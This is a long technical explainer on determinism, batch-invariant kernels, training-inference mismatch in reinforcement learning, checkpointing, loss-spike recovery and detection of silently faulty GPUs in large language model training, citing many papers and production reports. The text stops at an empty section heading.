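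An atomic addition lets many threads add to the same cell without losing any contribution, but it does not fix the order of the additions. If three thread blocks add the 256, 1 and 1 of the earlier BF16 example, the total is 258 when the 256 is added last and 256 otherwise. Kernels usually add in FP32, which reduces the difference but does not remove it. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that a language model's forward pass normally uses no atomic additions. In training, they are mainly used in the backward pass of attention, where many thread blocks contribute to the same gradients. *FoldAttention* (2026) reports tests in which ordinary attention kernels repeated their gradients exactly for at most 8% of the shapes.

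Changing the number of GPUs regroups a sum even if every addition has a fixed order. With tensor parallelism, one GPU might compute ((a + b) + c) + d, while two GPUs compute a + b and c + d and then add the results. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) fix this in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* by always adding in pairs, then in pairs of pairs. The additions are then the same whether the two halves are on one GPU or two. Without the fix, changing only the number of GPUs moved the score of Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, by more than 4% on a mathematics test.

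### Deterministic but not batch-invariant

A kernel can repeat its results exactly and still produce different bits for an item when the rest of the batch changes. Suppose a kernel sums the row (256, 0, 1, 1) in BF16. If the row is alone, the kernel splits it between two multiprocessors to keep both busy. They compute 256 + 0 = 256 and 1 + 1 = 2, and the total is 258. In a batch of four rows, each multiprocessor has enough whole rows to work on, so one of them adds this row from left to right and gets 256, because 256 + 1 rounds to 256 each time. Each batch size gives the same result on every run, so the kernel is deterministic, but it is not batch-invariant.

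Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, shows the same effect with PyTorch's matrix multiplication. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times gave identical bits each time. But multiplying the first row of a 2,048-row matrix on its own gave values that differed from the same row of the full product by up to 1,669. The example exaggerates the effect because the multiplication adds large numbers that nearly cancel. Their absolute values sum to about 2 billion, so the difference is less than a millionth of that sum.

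Batch invariance matters most for inference, because a server's batches depend on who else is using it. Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B the same question about Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were the same.

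### What DeepSeek changed

DeepSeek wanted pretraining, later training and inference to agree bit for bit, so it needed both properties.

In the backward pass of DeepSeek's attention layers, many multiprocessors add to the gradients of the same keys and values. DeepSeek replaced the atomic additions with a separate buffer for each multiprocessor. When all the multiprocessors have finished, the program adds the buffers in a fixed order.

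The expert layers had a similar problem. Several ranks write tokens to the same buffer on a receiving rank, and normally the ranks assign positions as the tokens arrive. The order of the tokens in the buffer then affects the order in which the backward pass adds their gradients. DeepSeek fixes the order of the tokens on each rank in advance and gives each sending rank its own part of the buffer.

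DeepSeek gave up split-k matrix multiplication in most cases. Each output of a matrix multiplication is a long sum, and split-k divides that sum among several multiprocessors when there are too few outputs to keep the GPU busy. This helps with small batches, but the grouping of the terms then depends on the batch size. DeepSeek replaced NVIDIA's cuBLAS library with its own, DeepGEMM, and reports that its optimized version matches or beats split-k in most major cases. One multiplication has only 24 outputs per token, so it still needs split-k for very small batches. In that case, one kernel writes out each partial sum and a second kernel adds them in a fixed order.

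Attention during text generation has the same difficulty, and DeepSeek solved it with two kernels. The first handles each sequence on a single multiprocessor. On a GPU with 108 multiprocessors, a batch of 120 sequences would leave 12 for a second round, with 96 multiprocessors idle. The second kernel spreads each of these remaining sequences over several multiprocessors but adds the numbers in the same order as the first, so a sequence gets the same bits from either kernel. DeepSeek calls the remaining overhead negligible.

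### What deterministic training costs

Much of the slowdown from making a run repeatable comes from the backward pass of attention. According to *FoldAttention*, the deterministic modes of FlashAttention-3 and FlashAttention-4 take 24% and 19% longer, respectively, than the ordinary modes. If the backward pass of attention takes 15% of a training step, a 24% slowdown in it lengthens the whole step by less than 4%.

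Newer kernels further reduce the slowdown from determinism. *DASH* reschedules the work so that multiprocessors spend less time waiting for their turn to add, which makes the deterministic backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast. *FoldAttention* uses a sum whose result does not depend on the order of its terms, so its thread blocks don't have to wait for one another. With FoldAttention, the training step time for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model was within 0.5% of the time with nondeterministic kernels, and three runs of 2,000 steps ended with identical weights.

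Engineers also have to change settings in several layers of software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) lists these settings for reinforcement learning with Megatron and SGLang, a program for running language models. The team used FlashAttention-2 because FlashAttention-3 lacked a suitable deterministic backward pass in that setup. It also turned on Megatron's deterministic mode, fixed NCCL's all-reduce algorithm and set PyTorch to reject nondeterministic operations. To make random sampling repeatable, SGLang derives the random numbers for each answer from that request's seed. Two runs of Qwen3-8B then produced identical curves.

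### Why reinforcement learning needs two programs to agree

In reinforcement learning, an inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang generates the attempts, and a trainer computes the gradients. Both load the same weights, but their kernels round differently, so they give the same token slightly different probabilities.

The simplest training method, REINFORCE, averages

reward × ∇ log p(token)

over sampled tokens, where p is the trainer's probability. This average is correct only if the tokens were drawn with probability p, in which case the data are called on-policy. If the engine draws them with a different probability q, the data are off-policy.

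Suppose the trainer gives tokens A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and both earn a reward of 1, so training should favor neither. The gradient in the direction that makes A more likely is +0.5 when the engine samples A and −0.5 when it samples B. These updates cancel on average if the engine samples each token half the time. If it samples A 60% of the time, the average is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1, so training makes A more likely.

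Subtracting the average reward for each problem, as programs usually do, does not fully remove this drift. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) point out in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that the adjusted reward averages zero only at the start of an answer. Partway through a promising answer, the expected reward is above the problem's average, so the drift returns.

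Most tokens are barely affected, but a few can be far off. In *LongCat-Next* (2026), a token could have a probability above 0.4 in the engine and only 0.01 in the trainer, while the other tokens in the same answer differed by about 0.001. Mixture-of-experts models are especially vulnerable because a rounding error can change which expert the router picks when two have nearly equal scores, and every later layer then receives a different input. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that the differences in an ordinary model were consistent with BF16 rounding. In a mixture-of-experts model, some were much larger, and the differences grew as the two programs picked different experts in more layers.

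### Experiments with exact agreement

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tested whether the mismatch alone can ruin a run. It introduced VeXact, an inference engine that uses the trainer's model code and batch-invariant kernels. In *DETENT*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with their system, Detent. The table shows the rewards during training.

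| Model and method | Ordinary engine | Exact agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (mixture of experts), REINFORCE, VeXact | fell from 0.574 to 0.255 | rose to 0.753 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO, VeXact | near zero after about 1,665 steps | stayed around 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, GRPO, Detent | fell from 0.733 to 0.436 | rose to 0.843 |

GRPO is a widely used method that scores each attempt against the average of a group. The VeXact result for GRPO also held with other random seeds and with a small Llama model. This is good evidence that rounding differences alone can cause a collapse, but weaker evidence that they usually do, because Xin and colleagues chose a setup already known to collapse in BF16.

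### Correcting the mismatch

Importance sampling is an alternative to exact agreement that multiplies each token's gradient by p/q. In the example above, A gets a weight of 0.5/0.6 and B a weight of 0.5/0.4, and the average returns to zero. But a token with a probability of 0.4 in the trainer and 0.01 in the engine would get a weight of 40 and could dominate the update, so programs cap the weight or discard such tokens. Thinking Machines Lab found that a run with neither importance weights nor exact agreement collapsed, while runs with either one trained smoothly.

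GRPO makes several updates from each batch and compares every token's new probability with its old one. The program can either recompute the old probability in the trainer or use the one the engine recorded. In the VeXact experiments, recomputing it led to the reward's collapse to near zero, because the recomputed value differed from the probability the engine had used to sample the token. Using the recorded value avoided a total collapse, but the reward still fell to about 0.4. The best correction capped the weights of individual tokens and discarded whole answers whose total mismatch was too large. It came close to exact agreement, though the right thresholds are hard to choose without an exact run to compare against.

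Engineers can also reduce the mismatch. Running both programs in FP16 instead of BF16 makes rounding eight times finer. For mixture-of-experts models, the trainer can reuse the engine's choice of experts.

Bitwise agreement does not help with stale weights. To save time, many systems let the engine keep generating with old weights while the trainer moves on. Li and colleagues split the difference for each token into two parts:

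log p_new − log q = (log p_new − log p_old) + (log p_old − log q).

Here p_old is the probability the trainer computes with the weights the engine used. The first part comes from stale weights and grows as training continues. The second part comes from rounding and stays roughly constant. Matching kernels remove only the second part.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B for 40 steps on arithmetic puzzles. On-policy training reached 46.5% accuracy. With an engine that rounded to FP8, accuracy was 26.4% without a correction. Score centering, which subtracts the average drift (the 0.1 in the example above), brought it back to 46.5%. With weights up to 40 steps old, score centering reached only 12.2%, and adding importance weights raised this to 32.0%. A team that generates with old weights therefore needs to correct for them even if its kernels match perfectly.

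### What batch-invariant inference costs

Reported costs range from a few percent to several times the normal running time.

*CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps most of the ordinary kernels and controls the batch size instead. With a fixed batch size, most of these kernels compute the same bits for an item at any position in the batch. CoRun therefore processes each prompt alone and, during generation, pads every batch to the same size with dummy entries.

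| System | Test | Time relative to ordinary inference |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, first version | 1,000 short answers, Qwen3-8B, one GPU | 2.1× |
| Thinking Machines Lab, better attention kernel | same | 1.6× |
| SGLang, September 2025 | 256 requests, Qwen3-8B, one GPU | 1.24–1.55× |
| Batch-invariant kernels in CoRun's test | one token for each of 32 requests | 4.6× |
| CoRun | same | 1.7× |
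| SGLang's and vLLM's deterministic modes in Detent's tests | 30B and 70B models, four GPUs | 1.67–10.3× |
| Detent, November 2026 | same | 1.04–1.17× |

Thinking Machines Lab's first repeatable version took 55 seconds, compared with 26 seconds without repeatability. An improved version took 42 seconds, which is the 61.5% overhead that people often cite. The company had not tried hard to optimize either version. SGLang's average overhead of 34.35% is for its two faster attention options.

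The tests also differ in scale and server load. In a small model on one GPU, batch invariance mainly slows matrix multiplication and attention. Larger setups also can't use their fastest all-reduce or, in mixture-of-experts models, their tuned expert kernels. Some of the highest ratios come from overloaded servers, where the queue keeps growing because the engine is slower.

Detent is faster because it controls which kernels are chosen without changing the kernels themselves. SGLang's and vLLM's deterministic modes use one conservative kernel for each operation, but Xin and colleagues observed that many fast kernels are batch-invariant once their settings are fixed. Detent analyzes the code that picks the kernels and finds the smallest set of values it must hold constant, which was six for Llama-3.1-70B and nine for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

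One such setting is how attention splits a long text. An ordinary kernel might split a text of 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250 when the batch is small, and keep it as a single piece when the batch is large. If the piece size is fixed at 256 tokens instead, the text is always split into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. The order of addition then no longer depends on the batch, and the kernel can still spread the work over several multiprocessors.

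Near-normal speed depends on tuning these settings for the expected traffic. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, processing long documents with settings tuned for chat took up to 4.17 times as long as with the best settings. Reinforcement learning suits this approach fairly well because a team knows its own workload. In one test with an 8-billion-parameter model, Detent's generation took 1.03 times as long per token as usual, and the trainer reproduced every token's probability exactly. In the GRPO run in the earlier table, the whole process took 1.18 times as long. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes an earlier system that achieved exact agreement for a 1.7-billion-parameter model but ran 2.4 times slower.

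A deterministic mode may not work for every model. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang on two models. With Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's mode passed every comparison. SGLang's passed with one attention kernel, but with another, the results of generating a text token by token matched those of processing it all at once in only 3 of 384 cases. Reinforcement learning needs this match because the engine generates text token by token and the trainer processes it all at once. With Gemma3-4B, every configuration of both modes had mismatches. Qin and colleagues built an engine with a machine-checked proof of determinism, but it is slower than SGLang's deterministic mode.

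### Can repeatability preserve a bug?

A deterministic program can be wrong every time. A kernel that always returned zeros would be deterministic and batch-invariant, and Qin and colleagues note that an engine can meet their definition and still compute the wrong probabilities. Repeatability can also make a fault harder to get past. If a batch makes the loss explode, the loss will explode again every time a deterministic run restarts from the same checkpoint, while a nondeterministic run might get past that batch by chance.

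Making the engine and the trainer match in reinforcement learning also removes a useful check. When they use different kernels, an unusually large gap between their probabilities can reveal a bug in either one. If both use the same faulty kernel, the gap is zero, so a team that shares kernels should keep comparing them with an independent reference.

Determinism makes bugs much easier to find because they repeat. Engineers can replay the bad step, save more intermediate results each time and change one part at a time until the problem disappears. Qiu and Yao traced the rounding failure in FlashAttention in much this way, by replaying the same data in the same order. Deterministic training also reveals some faults that ordinary runs can obscure. The effects of a missing barrier or a defective chip can look like the harmless differences between ordinary repeats, but in a deterministic run any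 difference is a warning. Thinking Machines Lab makes a similar argument against loosening a test's tolerance whenever the test fails.

Two identical runs provide no more evidence than one about whether a new design is better, so a team still has to train with several seeds to find out.

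## Catching errors during a run and recovering from crashes

Engineers can replay a bad step only if they know which one it was. They usually know after a crash, when their main concern is lost time, but a silent error may not show up on the run's graphs.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its 405-billion-parameter model, lists 466 interruptions (47 planned and 419 unexpected) in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs, or one every 2.78 hours. If every GPU causes interruptions at the same rate, 100,000 GPUs would have one every 2.78 × 16,384 / 100,000 = 0.46 hours, or about 27 minutes. At the same per-GPU rate, the 384 GPUs that trained the BLOOM model in 2022 would have had 1.4 interruptions a week. This is consistent with *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, which reports one or two GPU failures a week for that run.

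Failure rates vary between clusters. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs. It also reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day for a regular Meta job on 32,000 GPUs. At that rate, with eight GPUs per server, a job on 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted about every 50 minutes. Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions in the smaller job, most often through GPU memory faults, and software bugs caused 7%.

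### How often to save a checkpoint

A checkpoint stores the parameters, the optimizer's running averages and the position in the training data so that a run can continue from it. According to Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*, each full BLOOM checkpoint took up 2.3 TB, while the BF16 parameters alone took up 329 GB.

After a crash, the run goes back to its latest checkpoint and repeats the steps since then. Let C be the time that training pauses for each save, T the interval between saves and M the average time between failures. Saving takes up a share C/T of the time. A failure comes, on average, halfway through an interval and costs T/2 of repeated work, which is a share T/(2M). The total loss,

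C/T + T/(2M),

is smallest when the two parts are equal, so the best interval is T = √(2CM). *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) traces this formula to a 1974 paper by Young.

With one minute to save and 2.78 hours between failures, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 1 × 167), or about 18 minutes. Saving and repeated work then each take 5.5% of the time, not counting the restart. With a failure every 27 minutes, the best interval is 7.4 minutes, and saving and repeated work together take about 27% of the time. This figure is rough because the formula assumes that failures are much further apart than saves.

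If training pauses for only one second per save, the loss in the 2.78-hour example falls from 11% to 1.4%. Slower saving increases the loss. Saves took about five minutes on the clusters in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024), which would make the best interval between saves 41 minutes at the example's failure rate. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the report on the trillion-parameter model Ling-1T, derives the same formula and reports a 48-minute interval in training.

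Recovering from silent errors requires keeping older checkpoints too, because the latest one may already contain the error. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes six open models with up to 375 billion parameters, reports that the team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps. They deleted most of these over time but usually kept one from every 5,000 steps.

### Restarting without stopping everything

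In an ordinary restart, the system replaces the failed machine, restarts the program on every GPU, reconnects the GPUs and loads the checkpoint. The usual measure of success is effective training time, the share of elapsed time spent on useful training.

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteRobust, a system that shortens most of the steps in recovering from a crash. Each machine copies its part of the checkpoint to its own main memory and to another machine's while training continues. Each save paused training for at most 0.04 seconds in tests, so a run can save at every training step. ByteRobust also keeps a few spare machines ready with their software already loaded. ByteDance estimates that four spares are enough 99% of the time for a job on 1,024 machines.

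ByteRobust also avoids long searches for the cause of a hang. It compares which line of code each machine has reached, since healthy machines mostly stop at the same line. It then removes the whole group containing the machines that stopped elsewhere, even if six or seven of the group's eight machines are fine. A three-month run on 9,600 GPUs reached up to 97% effective training time.

At 100,000 GPUs, restarting everything after each failure takes too long. Salpekar and colleagues found that setting up the connections alone took about 200 seconds on 98,000 GPUs, compared with 17 seconds on 16,000, and that the whole restart took up to 10 minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, a 10-minute restart would leave only 8 minutes for training, or 44% of the time.

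Meta divided 98,000 GPUs into 12 replicas, each with a full copy of the model. If a GPU fails, only its replica restarts, and the other 11 continue with a smaller batch. The returning replica copies the latest parameters and optimizer state from a healthy one while the others compute their next gradients. It then adds a gradient of zero to the all-reduce, receives the same total as the others and makes the same update, so all 12 match again.

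Salpekar and colleagues calculate that each 18-minute cycle would have 8 minutes at full speed, 7 minutes with 11 replicas and 3 minutes stopped, for an average of (8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80% of full speed. But in their one full-scale test, training stopped for about 3 minutes when a replica failed and another 100 seconds when it returned. The 3-minute total in their calculation seems to depend on two fixes that Meta had not yet tested at that scale. Without them, the average would be about 72%.

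| System | GPUs | Effective training time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | over 90% | production run |
| ByteRobust | 9,600 | up to 97% | production run |
| Meta, full restart | 32,000 | 95–97% | production run |
| Meta, full restart | 100,000 | 44% | calculation |
| Meta, one replica restarts | 98,000 | 80% | calculation from one test |
| Leto | 131,072 | over 95% | simulation |

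The last row comes from *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026), which describes a system that keeps the model's state in GPU memory when the training process dies. A second process on the same machine then takes over without loading a checkpoint. This works only if the hardware is still usable, and the simulation covers only failures that leave it usable.

A smaller batch could in principle harm the model. Meta tested this in smaller training runs on 256 GPUs by repeatedly removing replicas, and found no clear difference in final loss or test scores. But a run that loses replicas is no longer identical to one without failures, so replaying it exactly would also require a record of which replicas took part in each step.

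In reinforcement learning, the programs that generate attempts can fail separately from the trainer. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) presents a system that restarts only the part that failed. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter model, its effective training time was 80%. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training job that restarted entirely when the trainer failed, but lost little work because it saved every two steps.

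People also stop runs on purpose to change code or data, and these restarts made up 17% of the incidents that Wan and colleagues counted in three months at ByteDance. Each change can introduce an error, so ByteDance's engineers sometimes go back several steps and check that the new code reproduces the old losses bit for bit. Argonne National Laboratory runs a similar check when it merges outside updates into its training framework, which it did 46 times in seven weeks. It runs 50 deterministic steps and requires the loss, gradient norm and peak memory use to match those of the earlier version exactly.

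### What the loss and gradient curves show

During a run, engineers mainly watch the loss and the gradient norm, the overall size of the gradient. ByteRobust treats a fivefold rise in either one, or a NaN, as a sign of a fault. For the largest K2-Horizon model, whose loss was normally around 0.9, a program checked the recent losses every 30 minutes. It restarted the run from a checkpoint if the loss stayed above 0.97 for ten steps in a row and went above 1.2 at least once.

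The loss can suddenly jump, or spike, even when the code has no bug. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) shows that Adam's running average of squared gradients can shrink while gradients are small, until the updates become too large and the loss jumps. Data can also contribute. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that batches with spikes often contained long repeated sequences, but the same sequences also appeared in batches without spikes.

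The largest K2-Horizon model had 376 spikes in pretraining, counting those that recurred in replays. Of these, 222 occurred in stretches of training that the team later discarded, so a loss curve made only from the surviving stretches would leave out most of them.

The gradient norm gives almost no advance warning of a spike. In the K2-Horizon data, a spike was more likely after a high norm only within the next ten steps, and by the time the norm rose, the spike may already have begun.

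A serious problem can also fail to show up in the curves. During a later stage of training, the K2-Horizon model with 3.7 billion parameters lost about 28 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, and 15 points on GSM8K, a mathematics test, without a jump in the loss. Both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint the team tested. Developers can also overlook a problem that does show up in the curves. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) mentions that BloombergGPT's loss stayed flat for seven days before a developer noticed.

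### BLOOM's drifting copies

BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model trained over three and a half months, had an error that neither curve revealed. Tensor parallelism split only the model's large matrices, so every rank held a full copy of the small normalization layers. These copies stay equal only if every rank applies the same updates.

The run used a DeepSpeed optimizer that clips gradients, scaling them down when their norm exceeds a limit. A bug made it clip the gradients of the copied layers only on the first GPU. Suppose two GPUs each hold a copy of a weight equal to 1, its gradient is 0.4, the step size is 0.1, and clipping should halve the gradient. With plain gradient descent, the first GPU moves the weight to 0.98 and the second moves it to 0.96. The copies drift further apart whenever clipping is active.

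The loss looked normal, probably because each rank's share of the large matrices adapted to that rank's own copy of the normalization layers. The damage appears when someone merges the ranks' pieces into a single model, which can keep only one copy of each layer. When Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small model, merging raised its validation loss by 1.1% after 2,000 steps and 3.1% after 4,000.

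BLOOM's developers found the drift after 10 days, while investigating another error. They needed nine more days to merge the copies and limit the damage.

A simple comparison of hashes across ranks would have caught the problem much sooner. Each rank can compute a hash, a short fingerprint of its data, for every layer it shares with other ranks. If two ranks have different hashes for the same layer, their copies of it differ. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes hash checks that were meant mainly to detect defective GPUs but also exposed data races, faulty collective operations and copies that had diverged.

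### Learning checks from good runs

A hash check helps only if someone has thought to write it. TrainCheck, built by Jiang and colleagues, instead learns rules from programs known to work. These rules are called training invariants because they should hold throughout a correct run.

1. TrainCheck runs a good program, such as an official example, and records its calls to PyTorch and other libraries. It also records changes to the model and optimizer, storing a hash of each array to save space.
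2. It fills in five rule templates with the functions and variables it has seen. One template requires two values to be equal, and another requires certain calls to happen in a fixed order.
3. It tests each candidate rule on the recordings and separates the cases where the rule holds from those where it fails. It then looks for a condition that tells them apart, and discards the rule if there is none.
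4. In a new training run, it records only what the chosen rules need and reports any violation.

TrainCheck inferred the rule for the BLOOM bug from a run on just two GPUs. Some parameters were equal on both ranks, and these had a flag showing that tensor parallelism had not split them. The rule therefore requires two tensor-parallel ranks to hold equal copies of every parameter with this flag. For every pair of parameters that matched, 38 did not, so a method that kept only common patterns would have discarded the rule. In a reproduction of the bug, clipping began in the second step and TrainCheck reported the drift in the third.

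Jiang and colleagues designed the tool after studying 88 silent errors, 70 of them from GitHub. User code and training frameworks each caused 32% of the errors, mathematical operations and hardware 12% each, and compilers 8%. These shares don't show how common each cause is in practice, because the team picked well-documented cases with a known cause.

In a test on 20 real errors, TrainCheck caught 18, each within one training step of the fault taking effect. Alarms based on spikes, trends and outliers in the loss, accuracy and gradient norm caught 2 between them, and two research tools that check the shapes of arrays, PyTea and NeuRI, caught 1. Six of the errors were an easier test because they came from the study that had guided TrainCheck's design. TrainCheck caught all six and 12 of the other 14, missing a wrong calculation of when training should end and an error in saving a checkpoint.

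TrainCheck also helped explain six new bugs whose symptoms users had reported without knowing the cause. Developers had fixed three of them by the time of publication. In one case, a user created the optimizer before a PyTorch tool rebuilt the model for data parallelism. The optimizer kept updating the old parameters, so the model learned nothing.

On programs without known bugs, TrainCheck's false alarm rate stayed below 2% when it learned from five or six similar programs, and below 5% when it learned from two or three. An engineer may still have many reports to read, because six example programs can produce about 3,000 rules. In the optimizer case, 52 of 100 reports were real. Some of the false ones flagged the program for never calling ReLU, a function its model did not use.

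The team cut the rules to about 100 for practical use. Checking them usually slowed training by less than 2%, although very small programs took up to 1.6 times as long. TrainCheck monitors only Python code, so it cannot check operations inside a GPU kernel, and it does not work with PyTorch's compiler. Hashes also cannot show whether a difference is small enough to be rounding error. Telling such a difference from a bug still requires numerical tests, such as a comparison with a single-device run.

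### What to do when the loss jumps

The best response depends on how long the spike lasts. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) distinguishes narrow spikes, which last a few steps and do little harm, from wide ones, which can push test scores down to the level of guessing. In *K2-V2* (2025), the report on K2-Horizon's predecessor, training continued through a narrow spike but went back to an earlier checkpoint after a cluster of wide ones. For a wide spike or a NaN, a sensible order is:

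1. **Stop** the run, and keep the faulty state and the last checkpoint from before the jump.
2. **Replay** the steps from that checkpoint with the same code, data and random numbers.
3. **Compare** the replay with the original, starting with the first step that differs.
4. **Roll back** further or **skip the data** if the jump returns and the cause is still unclear.

If a jump disappears when a deterministic run is repeated, this suggests a cause such as a defective GPU or a data race. The disappearance is only weak evidence if the run is not deterministic. If the jump returns on different machines, the likely causes are the code, the data and the optimizer state.

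ByteRobust tries simpler remedies before a detailed replay. It tests the machines and replaces any that seem faulty, then restarts the job, then returns to an older version of the code. If all this fails, it replays the job on small groups of machines to find the faulty one. Across 19 large jobs, replacing machines resolved 33% of failures, restarting 23% and older code 9%, while only 1% needed the group replay. However, *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 504-GPU cluster, found that only 4 of 12 series of automatic restarts succeeded.

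The largest K2-Horizon model shows why a team may need to restart from an earlier checkpoint. Near step 199,555, its loss jumped from about 0.9 to 18. The run restarted from step 199,500, but five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked within the next few steps. Restarting from step 196,000 got the run past this point. More spikes followed, and the run restarted over forty times from step 200,500 until engineers went back to step 200,000.

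The run later passed the same point without a spike, so if the data order stayed the same, the data alone cannot explain the first spike. The model and optimizer had presumably reached a slightly different state the second time. If the run had been fully deterministic, the engineers would have had to change something, such as the data or the learning rate, to avoid the spike.

Google's training run for PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, had about 20 loss spikes. According to *COPUS* (2026), the team went back about 100 steps each time and skipped the data that had triggered the spike. *Every FLOP Counts* describes a milder method, in which the program skips the update, moves the data to a later batch and lowers the learning rate if the spike continues.

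Skipping data can let a run continue without fixing the cause of a spike. The biased rounding that Qiu and Yao traced in FlashAttention built up over many steps, so skipping one batch would not have removed it. If spikes keep returning, the team should also recompute a bad step with FP32 attention and with the last version of the code that trained without spikes.

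## Finding a GPU that computes wrong answers

If a loss spike disappears when the same steps run on other machines, the cause may be silent data corruption (SDC) from a defective GPU. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) describes defects that escape factory testing, appear early in a chip's life or develop as it wears out. A defect may hold one wire at 0 or 1 whatever the input, or delay a signal slightly, so that the chip sometimes reads a result before it is ready. Such a delay may cause errors only at certain voltages or clock speeds, in which case the chip works correctly most of the time.

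Error-correcting memory doesn't catch wrong calculations because it only protects stored numbers. It keeps check bits with each number and uses them to detect bits that change later. Suppose a circuit multiplies 3 by 5, but its lowest output wire is stuck at 0. The circuit returns 14 (1110 in binary) instead of 15 (1111). The memory then stores 14 with the correct check bits for 14, so it finds no error when the number is read.

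*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) simulated permanent faults in individual logic gates of a data-center GPU. The simulated GPU's caches and memory had error correction, but about 25,000 simulations ended in silent corruption, compared with 28,000 that ended in a detected error or a hang. Of the wrong values, 51% were zeros, 48% were other ordinary numbers and only 1% were NaN or infinity. A check for NaN would therefore miss nearly all the wrong values. It could still catch more than 1% of the faults, because one fault can corrupt thousands of values and the check needs only one NaN to detect it.

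### How often it happens

Tyagi and colleagues cite two estimates of how often silent data corruption occurs in large training runs. Meta attributed six of the 419 unexpected interruptions (1.4%) in its 54-day Llama 3 run to silent data corruption, or one every nine days. Google estimated one such event every week or two while it trained Gemini.

Meta's figure covers only errors that interrupted the run, and evidence from ByteDance suggests that most errors do not. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Aegis, a system that checks calculations during training. In 35 million GPU-hours, it found 18 incidents on 13 defective GPUs. At that rate, a run on 10,000 GPUs would have one about every eight days. Only three of the 18 caused a visible failure, such as a NaN loss.

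*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mentions 6,096 "implicit errors" at ByteDance in three months, which is easy to misread as a count of wrong computations. In the original data from Wan and colleagues, 5,506 of these were hangs and 442 were slowdowns. The other 148 were NaN values, which can come from bad data or faulty code as well as from a faulty GPU.

### What 23 defective GPUs had in common

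Zheng and colleagues studied 23 GPUs from ByteDance's clusters that had confirmed defects. Ten had failed offline tests based on real training work, and 13 had disrupted training runs. A quarter of the defects appeared in tests before deployment, another quarter within two months of deployment and 10% within six months. The remaining 40% appeared after around one year, so testing GPUs only when they are new is not enough. Once a GPU began to make errors, it usually made more of them over time. The vendor's analysis suggests that heavy computation had gradually changed the electrical resistance of the GPUs' circuits.

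The first wrong results came from many kinds of kernel. Matrix multiplication and a mixture-of-experts kernel accounted for four GPUs each, FlashAttention for three, and six other kinds of kernel for two each. The team tested the four GPUs that failed at matrix multiplication in several number formats:

| GPU | FP32 | FP64 | BF16 | FP16 | TF32 | INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | right | right | right | right | right |
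| 2 | wrong | wrong | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| 3 | right | wrong | right | right | right | right |
| 4 | wrong | wrong | right | right | wrong | wrong |

FP64 is an 8-byte format, and INT8 stores whole numbers in 1 byte. FP32 and FP64 run on the GPU's general arithmetic units, and the other four formats run on its tensor cores. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the high-precision units fail more often because they are larger and contain more transistors, though four GPUs are too few to confirm this. All four GPUs computed correct results in BF16 and FP16, so a stress test that multiplied matrices only in these formats would not have detected their faults. Training in BF16 still needs FP32 for other work, including parameter updates.

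Errors also depended on the data. One GPU made FP32 errors only when its inputs fell within certain ranges. On a defective GPU that Lei and colleagues examined, only one of 50 identical runs of a small language model produced a different loss. When Zheng and colleagues replayed the work that had exposed each defect, the share of replays that gave a wrong result ranged from 100% down to one in 100 million. Clock speeds, temperatures and counts of memory errors looked the same as on healthy GPUs.

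Standard tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs. Hardware diagnostics found 30%, and GPU-Burn, a common stress test, found 20%. PEPPA-X, a research tool that searches for inputs likely to expose errors, found 37.5%. An earlier ByteDance estimate put the detection rate of the vendor's tests at about 70%, but Lei and colleagues caught only two of eight faulty machines with those tests. They attribute the difference to selection, because all eight machines had already passed strict tests before entering the training cluster. Restarting a machine can also hide a defect temporarily. One GPU passed every offline test after a reboot but made errors again a month later.

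### Ten runs from one checkpoint

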